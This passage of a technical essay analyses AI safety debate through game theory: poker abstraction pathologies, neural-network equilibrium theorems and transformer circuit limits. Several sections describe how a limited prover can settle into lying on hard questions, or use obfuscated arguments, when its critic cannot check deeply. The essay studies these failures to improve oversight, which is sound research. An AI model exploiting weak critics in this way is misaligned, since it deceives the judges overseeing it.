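*w*(*σ*) = the minimum of *u*(*σ*, *τ*) over every *τ* in *T*,

and the exploitability of *σ* is *v* − *w*(*σ*). Suppose that *σ*\* and *τ*\* are an equilibrium between *S* and *T*. Then for every *σ* in *S*,

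*w*(*σ*) ≤ *u*(*σ*, *τ*\*) ≤ *u*(*σ*\*, *τ*\*) = *w*(*σ*\*).

The first step holds because a minimum over all replies can't exceed the result of one particular reply. The second holds because the player can't gain by leaving *σ*\*, and the last because the opponent can't gain by leaving *τ*\*. So *σ*\* has the best guarantee in *S*, which makes it the least exploitable strategy in the class. If a larger class *S*′ includes all of *S*, its best guarantee is at least as good, so its least exploitable strategy is no more exploitable than *σ*\*.

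The last step fails when the opponent is limited. The strategy *τ*\* is then the reply most damaging to the player only within the opponent's own class, and a reply outside that class may do more damage. The player still maximizes a guarantee, but it covers only opponents in that class.

The left-hand column of the Leduc table follows the theorem, with values of 0.0, 55.2 and 69.0 in order of how much the player can see. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) uses the same theorem to work out what each piece of information is worth in Goofspiel, a bidding card game. Fujii hides features of the game from only one player and lets the opponent see all of them, so a finer view always means a less exploitable strategy.

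*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) shows how to train an abstracted player for limit hold'em against an opponent with the full strategy set. The purpose of abstraction in large games was to avoid storing a full strategy, and this method doesn't store one for the opponent. In each round of training, the algorithm samples some of the shared cards, works out the opponent's best replies in the part of the game that follows, and then discards them. The abstracted player converges to the least exploitable strategy in its class.

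This also fixes a problem that resembles overfitting. Johanson and colleagues show that when both players are abstracted, the strategy becomes more exploitable in the real game while the solver is still approaching the equilibrium of the abstract game.

### Which player should get the memory

A designer with a fixed amount of memory has to divide it between the program's own strategy and the opponent it trains against. Bard and colleagues tested nine combinations in limit Texas hold'em, with 5, 8 or 12 buckets per round for each side, and added three programs trained against an unrestricted opponent using Johanson and colleagues' method. They calculated each program's exploitability and played the programs against one another for 200 million games per pair. The table shows six of the twelve programs. Winnings are averaged over games against the nine programs trained against abstracted opponents.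 Exploitability and winnings are both in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per game.

| Own buckets | Training opponent's buckets | Exploitability | Average winnings | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 317.1 | −16.2 | 140 MB |
| 12 | 12 | 289.2 | +15.8 | 4,708 MB |
| 12 | 5 | 435.8 | +19.0 | 2,424 MB |
| 5 | 12 | 234.4 | −19.7 | 2,424 MB |
| 5 | unrestricted | 122.4 | −37.6 | 1,166 MB |
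| 12 | unrestricted | 87.3 | −11.5 | 3,450 MB |

The third and fourth programs use the same amount of memory but divide it in opposite ways between themselves and their opponent. The one that devotes more to itself wins the most money of all twelve programs but is also the most exploitable. The one that devotes more to its opponent is little more than half as exploitable but loses money overall against the other programs. The least exploitable program, in the last row, even loses narrowly to the 5-and-5 program, which takes 140 MB.

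Bard and colleagues advise designers to allocate memory according to the outcomes they fear. They suggest modeling the opponent finely if the worst case could mean people being injured or killed, and using the memory for the program's own strategy if it will mostly meet ordinary opponents. In worst-case play, the 5-bucket program trained against an unrestricted opponent is less than half as exploitable as the symmetric 12-bucket program and uses a quarter of the memory.

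These experiments also found the first pathologies outside a toy game. Against a 12-bucket opponent, exploitability rose from 234.4 to 255.8 to 289.2 as the program's own buckets increased from 5 to 8 to 12. These are pathologies in a looser sense than the ones in Leduc hold'em, because the larger abstractions don't strictly subdivide the smaller ones. When both players' bucket counts increased together, exploitability fell at each step, from 317.1 to 312.8 to 289.2. This improvement was modest for more than thirty times the memory, but it is consistent with the competition record.

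### Better groupings since 2025

Recent work has mostly focused on which hands to merge, which can matter more than the number of buckets. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that leading methods classify a hand only by its present and future prospects and ignore how it developed. In the last round of limit hold'em, such a method can distinguish at most 20,687 classes of hand, compared with about 639 million if it also tracks the earlier rounds. In a smaller three-round game, keeping that history made the strategies much less exploitable, both against an unrestricted opponent and when both players used the abstraction. Fu and colleagues describe pathologies as rare, which seems right for carefully built abstractions, though this is a judgment from experience and no theorem supports it.

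Kim and Sandholm tested several ways of grouping cards into buckets in a simple poker game with 256 cards. More buckets generally meant lower exploitability when the buckets reflected the strength of the cards, but didn't help when they assigned cards to buckets at random.

In *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2026) run the solver briefly on the full game, record how much each hand is worth at each decision, and merge hands with similar records. Ten passes of the solver were enough to beat existing methods in most settings, and the largest reductions in exploitability exceeded 80%. In a later paper, *Abstraction Agent* (2026), Li and Huang had a language model read the rules and propose the features by which to compare hands. On two no-limit hold'em endgames, the resulting strategies were 25% to 30% more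 exploitable than those from a standard measure of hand strength when there were 20 buckets, but 60% to 64% less exploitable when there were 100.

A larger strategy space can still give a more exploitable strategy, as Waugh and colleagues showed. Kroer and Sandholm prove upper bounds on how exploitable an abstract strategy can be, for abstractions that merge situations with similar payoffs and probabilities. These bounds shrink as the merged situations become more alike, but actual exploitability can rise even as the bound falls.

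### What carries over to debate

The rows of the small matrix game could be a prover's policies and its columns a critic's, so the same pathologies can arise in debate. In general, making both debaters larger doesn't guarantee that they will play closer to the honest equilibrium of the full game. The hold'em results suggest that they often will, but the Leduc results show that a player whose strategy class includes a perfect strategy can still learn a bad one by training against a weak partner. Showing that a prover can represent the honest policy is therefore not enough. Even if the critic can also represent its part of the honest equilibrium, training may settle on a different equilibrium.

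The one-sided theorem also carries over, and it is a reason to give the critic more capacity. The proof above needs only an equilibrium, so the theorem applies even to the awkwardly shaped policy classes of neural networks, provided an equilibrium exists. At equilibrium against an unrestricted critic, a prover plays the policy with the best guaranteed win rate in its class. This is why a small prover facing a deep critic gives the short honest argument in the F, S and O game. But the guarantee is about winning, so it leads to honesty only if the judge's verdicts make honest arguments the safest ones available.

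A critic that is merely stronger comes with no such guarantee. In hold'em, a 12-bucket program improved each time its training opponent did, from 435.8 to 378.9 to 289.2, and then to 87.3 with an unrestricted opponent. The last improvement was by far the largest, but the same step may not be possible in debate. A computer can find the best reply to a poker strategy by working through the game, whereas a critic facing an obfuscated argument fails because it can't find the best reply.

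Developers should also be careful about choosing debaters by how often they beat other debaters. In the tournament that Bard and colleagues ran, this method would have selected the most exploitable program of the twelve.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to networks, because merging hands is a much simpler limitation than a network's limited capacity. A bucketed program plays all the hands in one bucket identically and can change how it plays one bucket without affecting the others. A network uses the same weights for every question, so it can't make such separate changes, and nobody chooses in advance which questions it will treat alike. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a closer case, in which the abstraction is learned, and reports that with enough capacity it mirrors the structure of Goofspiel. That system still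 merges situations into a limited number of abstract ones, which an ordinary debater doesn't do.

Poker also has no honest move. Bluffing is part of perfect play, and a program with zero exploitability bluffs as often as it should. Exploitability measures lost chips, which are all that matter in poker. In debate, it measures lost debates but not whether the debater's answers are false. The showdown at the end of a poker hand always identifies the better hand correctly, so these experiments don't show what limited players learn from a judge who makes mistakes.

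## Games between neural networks: what the existence theorems guarantee

Bowling and Veloso's broadest existence proof doesn't cover neural networks, so a prover network and a critic network may have no pair of settings from which neither can gain by changing its own. Theorists have found conditions under which such a pair exists, at least approximately, but the guarantees are weak for networks of realistic size.

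### Why a pair of networks may have no equilibrium

The classical minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in a zero-sum game if the payoff is concave in the maximizing player's choice and convex in the minimizing player's choice, and each player's set of choices is convex and compact. Concavity means that the payoff from the average of two choices is at least the average of their payoffs.

Networks violate the condition on payoffs even in tiny games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. The payoff is linear in each player's probability of showing heads. But a network sets that probability through its weights, for example as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θ*)) for a single weight *θ*. This S-shaped curve bends upward and then downward, so the payoff is neither concave nor convex in *θ*. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent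 Learning with Parameter Convergence* (Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) shows that the same problem arises in matrix games when players choose their probabilities through a softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities.

Matching pennies still has an equilibrium, at *θ* = 0 for both players, because one weight is enough to produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, give a condition that covers this case. An equilibrium in which each player uses a single setting of the weights exists if each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own weights, meaning that the payoff never falls and then rises again along any straight line through the space of weights. An S-shaped curve meets this condition, but there is no reason to expect that a large network's win rate does.

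The second obstacle is that the functions a network can represent don't form a convex set. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With suitable weights, the network can compute max(0, *x*) or max(0, −*x*). The average of these two functions is |*x*|/2, whose graph is a V. A network with one such unit can't produce a V, because its output is always flat on one side of the kink. If a game's equilibrium strategy is this V-shaped function, a player needs to average the outputs of two such networks to play it.

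Randomizing over whole networks removes both obstacles. Todorov and colleagues note that if payoffs are continuous and the weights lie in a compact set, the game always has an equilibrium in such mixtures. But the mixture might contain an enormous number of networks, and developers usually train one network for each role.

### From a mixture of networks to a single network

In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) prove that one pair of networks can be enough if the opponents it has to withstand are much smaller. They wanted to explain the success of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network turns random noise into fake images and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones.

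A GAN's payoff is a complicated function of the networks' weights but a simple function of what the networks produce. In the Wasserstein version, the payoff is the discriminator's average score on real images minus its average score on fakes. This is linear in the discriminator's scoring function with the generator fixed, and linear in the generator's distribution of images with the discriminator fixed. Gidel and colleagues call the scoring function and the distribution the players' *models*, and their theorem requires the payoff to be bilinear in the models in this sense.

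A debater's win rate is bilinear if the debater picks one policy at random before the debate and keeps to it throughout. If the debater instead randomizes separately at every turn, the win rate generally isn't bilinear, for the same reason that the forgetful penalty shooter needed to flip a single coin before the game.

The proof starts by enlarging each player's options to include every mixture of its networks. For a player whose model is a function, a mixture is a pointwise average. For a player whose model is a distribution, it means picking one of several networks at random and using its output. The enlarged sets are convex, so the classical theorem applies, and the game has a value *V* and an equilibrium. Players who could use any function or distribution would generally reach a different value.

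The next step shows that a small mixture nearly attains this equilibrium. Draw *K* networks at random from the equilibrium mixture and give them equal weight. Against any single opponent, the payoff of this sample is probably close to that of the full mixture, by the same reasoning that lets a poll of a thousand people stand in for a country. The sample has to do well against all opponents at once, of which there are infinitely many. But opponents with nearly identical weights get nearly identical payoffs, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. If each opponent has *p*′ parameters, some sample comes within *ε* of the value *V* against every one of them, with

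*K* ≤ (4*D*²*p*′/*ε*²) × log(4*LR*√*p*′/*ε*).

Here *D* is the most a player can change its payoff by switching networks, *R* is the largest weight allowed, and *L* is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the payoff can change as the weights change. The size of the mixture therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the opponents.

Finally, a single wider network imitates the mixture. This is easy for functions, because the wider network can run the *K* networks side by side, divide each output by *K*, and add the results. It computes the average exactly and has *K* times as many parameters as each original network. Two ReLU units can be combined in this way to make a V-shaped function.

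For distributions, the construction uses the random noise to choose among the small networks. Suppose each small network takes a random number between 0 and 1 as input. The large network divides that interval into *K* equal sections. When the number falls in section *k*, the large network rescales that section to the full interval and passes the result to the *k*th small network. Because a ReLU network is continuous, its output can't jump at the boundaries between sections, so it is wrong for a small share of inputs. The switching requires a few extra parameters per small network.

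The theorem needs narrower assumptions because of this construction. A player whose model is a distribution must be a ReLU network with one-dimensional noise. Its small networks must have outputs between 0 and 1 and stay constant outside the interval. Gidel and colleagues think the ReLU requirement is an artifact of the proof, but they expect noise of more than one dimension to be hard to handle. Language-model debaters don't meet these assumptions because they draw new random numbers for every word, and their output also depends on the question and the debate so far.

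### How small the covered opponents are

The last step multiplies the size of the network by *K*, and *K* itself grows with the size of the opponents, so the required number of parameters grows with the square of the opponents' size. Turned around, this means that a network with *p* parameters is guaranteed to be within *ε* of unbeatable only by subnetworks with about

*Cε*√(*p*/log(*R*√*p*/*ε*))

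parameters. For a network with 10 billion parameters, *ε* = 0.01 and *R* = 10, the expression inside the logarithm is 10^8 and its logarithm is about 18.4. The result is about 233 × *C*.

The appendix gives *C* = 1/(2*D*). If the payoff is a probability of winning, *D* is at most 1 and *C* is 1/2, which gives 117 parameters. The appendix also subtracts 6 and puts a factor of 4*L* inside the logarithm. With *L* = 1, which is generous, the network is protected against opponents with about 106 parameters. The table below repeats the calculation for other sizes.

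| Parameters in the network | Parameters in the opponents it withstands |
|---|---|
| 10^8 | 6 |
| 10^10 | 106 |
| 10^12 | 1,057 |
| 10^14 | about 10,100 |

A network would need about 1.4 × 10^24 parameters to withstand opponents with a billion. In a debate between two networks of 10 billion parameters, the theorem doesn't guarantee that either one can withstand the opponent it trained with.

Two further terms in the appendix weaken the guarantee when both players' models are distributions. First, imperfect switching between sections can add a loss of up to 2*L̃*/*R*, where *L̃* limits how fast the payoff changes with the distributions. If the payoff is a probability of winning, *L̃* can be 1, so with *R* = 10 the extra loss could reach 0.2, twenty times the *ε* in the calculation. Raising *R* to 200 reduces this to 0.01 and barely changes the number of parameters. Second, the appendix limits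 the opponents' weights to *R* times the ratio of the opponents' size to the network's, which is about one ten-millionth in the example. A network with weights that small produces almost the same output whatever its input, so it is a very weak opponent. Neither term applies when both players' models are functions.

The bound is a worst case, and Gidel and colleagues expect the mixtures to be small in practice. For example, if a GAN's discriminator can give every image a score of one half, that single function is its part of the equilibrium. Every version of the F, S and O game also has an equilibrium with one policy per player. The theorem therefore helps explain why training single pairs of networks can work, but it can't be used to certify any particular pair.

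### Colonel Blotto and convergence in training

Gidel and colleagues tested whether training finds good strategies in Colonel Blotto, which resembles Bowling and Veloso's game with regiments but is larger. Two players with equal armies divide them among three battlefields without seeing each other's choice. In the original game, a player wins a battlefield by sending more soldiers than the opponent. They replaced this rule with a smooth function of the difference in forces, so that training could follow its slope.

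Each player was a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 16 units. It took 16 random numbers as input and produced a division of the army. Both networks adjusted their weights at the same time, each to improve its own payoff. To measure how well a network played, the researchers sampled 5,000 of its divisions and searched for the division that did best against them. They repeated the training 40 times and averaged the results.

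The networks learned not to divide their forces evenly or put them all on one battlefield. An opponent can beat either plan by concentrating on two battlefields. The amount the best reply could win fell during training, as did the size of the weight updates.

This is better evidence for training single networks than the theorem is. Each network had only about 1,100 parameters and 16 random inputs instead of one. With so few parameters, the bound covers no opponents at any useful *ε*. The search for a reply considered every division of the army, not only those that a small network would choose. But a division among three battlefields is three numbers that add up to one, so the best reply is easy to find, as it is in poker but not in debate.

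A more recent theorem covers training itself. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) lists AI safety debates among its motivating examples. It proves that if two networks with one hidden layer take turns improving their weights from a suitable random start, they converge with high probability to an *ε*-approximate equilibrium. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*, so high precision takes few extra steps.

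The theorem requires each hidden layer to have on the order of *n*³/*d* units, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of inputs, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the shape of the payoff. For 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each, that is a billion units. Comparable results for training a single network require a width that grows only linearly with *n*. A network as wide as the theorem requires can fit practically any outputs on its training examples. The theorem therefore relies on ample capacity to reach an equilibrium, and it doesn't describe what happens when the network is too small to represent the honest strategy.

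The theorem also requires each player's payoff to include a term that is strongly curved in the network's own outputs, such as a penalty for extreme outputs. A plain reward for winning has no such term. A developer could add one, but the networks would then converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

### Players that can't find their best reply

*GANGs* (Oliehoek, van der Pol et al., 2017) introduced an equilibrium concept that covers both training failures and limits on the policy class. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani et al., 2018) developed it further.

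Computers store weights with limited precision, so a network of a given size has a finite, though huge, number of possible settings. This makes a GAN a finite zero-sum game, which has an equilibrium in mixtures of networks. That equilibrium is hard to find, because even the best reply to a fixed opponent is intractable to compute.

They therefore define a resource-bounded best response as the best strategy among the replies a player can compute with its resources. A resource-bounded Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which neither player, given one chance to compute such a response, finds anything better than its current mixture. If both players can always find a reply within *ε* of the best one, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium to within *ε*. If they can't, the definition doesn't limit how much a stronger opponent could win.

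In the F, S and O game, suppose the critic's class contains the deep check but training never finds it. If the prover lacks F, it plays O, the critic checks shallowly, and neither finds an improvement. This is a resource-bounded equilibrium but not a restricted equilibrium, since the critic would gain by switching to a policy in its own class. A developer who sees that training has settled can't tell which kind of equilibrium it has reached.

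Todorov and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment with players who can respond to each other's parameters, much as debaters could if they read each other's activations. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners come to cooperate if each one's behavior depends strongly enough on the other's parameters. Training set the strength of this dependence. The learners reached the cooperative outcome when the dependence started above the threshold for cooperation, but didn't reliably reach it when the dependence started at zero, even though the same networks could represent that outcome.

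Oliehoek and colleagues also give an algorithm, Parallel Nash Memory, that reaches a resource-bounded equilibrium. It keeps a collection of networks for each player, scores every network against every opposing one, and solves the table of scores for an equilibrium mixture. It then trains a new network for each side against the opponent's mixture. If the new networks do better, the algorithm adds them to the collections and repeats. Otherwise it stops. Irving and colleagues feared that debaters would forget how to beat old strategies. Parallel Nash Memory prevents this by never discarding a network.

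Oliehoek and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data made up of 9 or 16 clusters of points, which the generator had to imitate. They measured exploitability by training new networks to attack each finished solution. When the attackers had 453 parameters in total, the algorithm's solutions generally became harder to exploit as they grew, but ordinary GANs remained very exploitable even when they were larger. In a further test, the algorithm's solution lost almost nothing to stronger attackers, while the ordinary GAN lost even to weak ones.

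A debate developer could copy this design by keeping old critics and attacking each finished prover with new critics of increasing size. But the result depends on the attackers. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that the worst-case payoff might not improve as the collection grows, because there may always be "a part of the game we have not seen yet". For a prover, that unseen part could be an obfuscated argument that no critic has yet learned to refute.

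### The in-class gap and strategy completeness

Research on Markov games, in which the players' actions move the game from one state to another, measures how much a limited class can hide. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, study how to learn an equilibrium from a fixed record of past play. Each player *i* has a policy class Π*ᵢ*. Let *Vᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*) be its expected total reward when it plays *πᵢ* and the others play *π*₋*ᵢ*. The in-class gap of a set of policies *π* is the most that any player could gain by switching within its class:

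Gap_Π(*π*) = max over *i*, and over *π*′ in Π*ᵢ*, of *Vᵢ*(*π*′, *π*₋*ᵢ*) − *Vᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*).

A restricted equilibrium has an in-class gap of zero. The real gap has the same formula, except that *π*′ may be any policy. Zhang and colleagues prove their main results for the in-class gap and argue that it is reasonable when every player has limited representational power.

To connect the two gaps, they assume *strategy completeness*. Whatever the other players do within their classes, the best reply in a player's own class must come within *ε*_Π of the best reply of any kind:

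max over *π*′ in Π*ᵢ* of *Vᵢ*(*π*′, *π*₋*ᵢ*) ≥ max over all *π*′ of *Vᵢ*(*π*′, *π*₋*ᵢ*) − *ε*_Π.

Subtracting the player's current reward from both sides shows that the real gap is at most the in-class gap plus *ε*_Π. If the classes contain a best reply to everything, *ε*_Π is zero and every restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

The bound becomes weak when an important reply lies outside the class. In the F, S and O game with a small prover and a small critic, the prover plays O and wins with probability 0.8 on hard questions. The in-class gap is zero, but a critic with the deep check would raise its own win rate from 0.2 to 0.8. The real gap on hard questions is therefore 0.6, and *ε*_Π must be at least that large there.

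This gap is much smaller when averaged over all questions. If hard questions make up 5% of the total, the missing deep check lowers the critic's average payoff by only 0.03, and the missing F lowers the prover's by 0.005. Strategy completeness then holds with *ε*_Π = 0.03. A developer could prove that the two networks are within 0.03 of an equilibrium of the full game even though the prover would still lie on every hard question.

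There is also no general way to find *ε*_Π. *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025) shows that at a restricted equilibrium, full exploitability comes entirely from the difference between the best replies inside and outside the class. It can bound that difference for policies that choose each feature of a profile independently, if the payoff depends only on individual features and pairs of features. Other payoffs need a separate calculation or argument. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) analyzes another special case, in which players remember only a fixed window of the game's history. In debate, measuring the difference would require a critic that can check deeply, as measuring exploitability does.

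Training networks to imitate an honest equilibrium closely may not avoid this problem, because a small error in one player's policy can completely change the other's best reply. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation in Markov games, obtains its general upper bounds by assuming that best replies change only a little near an equilibrium. The F, S and O game violates this assumption at its threshold of one third, where a tiny drop in the rate of deep checks changes the prover's best reply from S to O.

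Other researchers also use in-class equilibria because they are easier to reach. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, describe their class-restricted equilibrium as weaker than the standard one but can learn it in a wider range of games. Economists have a similar concept, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a best response within a restricted set of policies, such as those that depend on prices but not on the full state of the economy. Both concepts are sensible for predicting or training limited players. But debate aims to find out whether an answer is true, and two networks can reach an in-class equilibrium without helping to establish that.

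### A stable pair can still be dishonest

These theorems all depend only on payoffs. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the F, S and O game without changing the win rates would leave every equilibrium unchanged. Therefore, no existence theorem can rule out the equilibrium in which the small prover lies on every hard question.

The sampling argument in Gidel and colleagues' proof shows how the same problem arises in GANs. A generator could memorize a large random sample of real photographs and output one of them each time. If the sample is large enough, every discriminator of a given size gives it nearly the same average score as it gives all real photographs. The sample needed grows roughly in proportion to that size. When this generator faces a discriminator that gives every image the same score, the generator can't change the payoff, and the discriminator can gain at most *ε* by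 switching to another of that size, so the two are in approximate equilibrium. Yet the generator never produces a new image, and a discriminator large enough to recognize the stored photographs would beat it easily.

In the full game, the generator's best strategy is to reproduce the true distribution of images, just as the designers of debate want honest play to win when every policy is available. When the players are limited, the generator only has to pass the tests that discriminators in the class can carry out, and a prover facing limited critics likewise only has to pass the tests those critics can carry out.

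Limits on the players can sometimes help. Gidel and colleagues point out that a StarCraft program trained against opponents with superhuman speed and precision would learn to defend against attacks that no person could make. They suggest limiting the opponents to make them exploit real weaknesses in the program's play instead of quirks in its vision system. A debate designer might similarly want a class too small to contain arguments that work only by exploiting the judge's quirks. But such arguments may well take less capacity than honest ones. Shrinking the class would then remove the honest arguments first. The outcome depends on what a network of a given size can compute.

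## Transformers as debaters: what a network of fixed size can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a fixed number of layers and produces one new token. The number of layers is the same for hard and easy questions, so a debater that has to answer immediately can do only a limited number of computing steps in a row, however many facts its weights store. If it writes out its reasoning first, each token gives it another pass through the layers. These extra passes add to the network's capacity, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely by how much.

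### Circuits and depth

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates joined by wires that never form a loop. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the circuit would take to run if every gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready. A million two-input gates have a depth of 20 if they are arranged as a balanced tree, compared with a million if they are arranged in a row.

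Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length *n*. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if some family solves it with the same depth at every length and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Addition and multiplication are in TC⁰. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits can't compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

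TC⁰ lies inside P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe P is much larger, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still lists whether the two are equal as an open question.

### Answering in one pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of what other positions hold (attention), then does a short calculation on the result. A few levels of majority gates can compute these averages for all positions at once. The number of layers doesn't grow with the text, so the depth of the whole circuit stays constant, as TC⁰ requires.

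The proof assumes that the network's numbers have on the order of log *n* bits, which is enough to point to any position in the text. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on unlimited precision. The result also covers uniformity, the requirement that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for any length. Without this requirement, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and a family of circuits could contain the answers to problems no algorithm solves.

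Later work has strengthened this limit. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves it under a stricter uniformity condition, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond anything practical. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that networks whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real hardware, stay within AC⁰. For example, the 16-bit format used for Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so the model can't spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens.

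A network of constant depth can still perform many operations in a row. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated that one pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B, at its maximum text length, involves at most 11,662 simple operations in a row. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so a long sum requires several steps, and doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps. For the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 at 256,000 tokens. The depth of a pass is proportional to the number of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out, so a developer who wants more steps in a row has to build a deeper network or let the network write out intermediate steps.

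### What written steps add

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens in this chain.

| Reasoning tokens, for input length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with about log *n* memory |
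| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A very short chain of thought adds little because there are few possible short chains. A shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and pick the one the network would have written.

In the proof for longer chains, each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer with a tape and a moving head. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol it wrote. The construction assumes an idealized form of attention, which gives equal weight to the positions it selects and ignores the rest, and a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers. The "exactly P" result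 therefore applies to this idealized design.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a version for circuits, in which a transformer with *T* written steps can evaluate any circuit of *T* gates, using one token per gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, and the rest of the layer applies the gate. Once a value is written, the next pass can read it like part of the question, so the depth of the calculation so far no longer matters. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the network's parameters, so it needs a different network for each input length.

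They also trained small transformers on four problems, including the evaluation of random circuits. Some networks were trained only on the final answers, and others learned to write the value of each gate in turn. A third group was trained to predict the gate values but could not write them down and read them back, which controls for the extra information in those values. On the three problems thought to be inherently serial, the networks that wrote their steps always did best, by a wide margin when the networks had few layers. In combining a series of rearrangements of five objects, networks that did not write their steps mostly did no better than guessing.

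A debater would seldom need to work gate by gate. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers can run ordinary algorithms, such as sorting, using roughly log² *t* tokens per instruction, where *t* is the number of instructions and is at least as large as the input. Earlier constructions needed about *t*² tokens in total. Ignoring constants, a program of a million instructions would then take about 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. These networks differ slightly from standard transformers in that their width grows slowly with the length of the task, they reason in vectors instead of words, or they include a recurrent layer, which carries information from one token to the next.

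### A debate about a circuit

Suppose a question describes a circuit of *s* gates and its input, and asks for the output. Alice says the output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives two ways to run this debate, which require the debaters to do very different things.

In the shorter debate, Alice and Bob trace the circuit from the output gate back to the input. The circuit's levels alternate between AND gates and OR gates. If the output gate is an AND, Alice must point to one of its inputs that is 0. That input comes from an OR gate, and since Bob says this gate outputs 1, he must point to one of the OR gate's inputs that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth.

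To play honestly, a debater must know the value of any gate that the walk might reach. Finding these values is the circuit value problem, which is P-complete, so a shallow circuit that solved it could be adapted to solve every problem in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer that answers in one pass can play the honest side on every circuit, whether as Alice or Bob. A transformer that writes out its reasoning first can evaluate the gates in order, using about one token per gate, and refer back to their values at every turn.

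In the longer debate, which the paper calls cross-examination, Alice writes out the value of every gate. Bob then either accepts her list or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming a gate takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads those bits, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits, and checks Bob's claim. Bob wins if the claim is correct, or if he names the output gate and Alice's list gives it the value 1.

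A false answer always leaves an error for Bob to find. If Alice's final value is wrong, some gate in her list is the first with a wrong value. That gate's inputs are correct, so its value can't follow from them.

In this version, Bob can check Alice's list without evaluating the circuit himself, by comparing each value with the two values it depends on. He can make all these comparisons at once. This is a shallow computation within TC⁰, so a critic that answers in one pass could do it. The prover in the F, S and O game lied when its critic couldn't check deeply, but here Alice's list makes a shallow check sufficient. Alice's task is still serial, but the list also serves as her chain of thought, and she only has to evaluate one gate for each new value.

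*Debate is efficient with your time* assumes "all-powerful" debaters and leaves debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Its protocol partly solves this problem for circuits of moderate size, because Alice needs about *s* easy steps and Bob needs one shallow check.

### Twenty-three bits for the judge

The costs for Alice and the judge grow at very different rates.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Values Alice writes |
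|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 13 | 1,024 |
| 2²⁰ | 23 | 1,048,576 |
| 2³⁰ | 33 | 1,073,741,824 |

For a circuit a thousand times larger, the judge needs ten more bits and Alice needs a thousand times as many tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can handle at once. Alice's list for a million gates would not fit in that window even at one token per gate, and the chains in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments use four tokens per gate.

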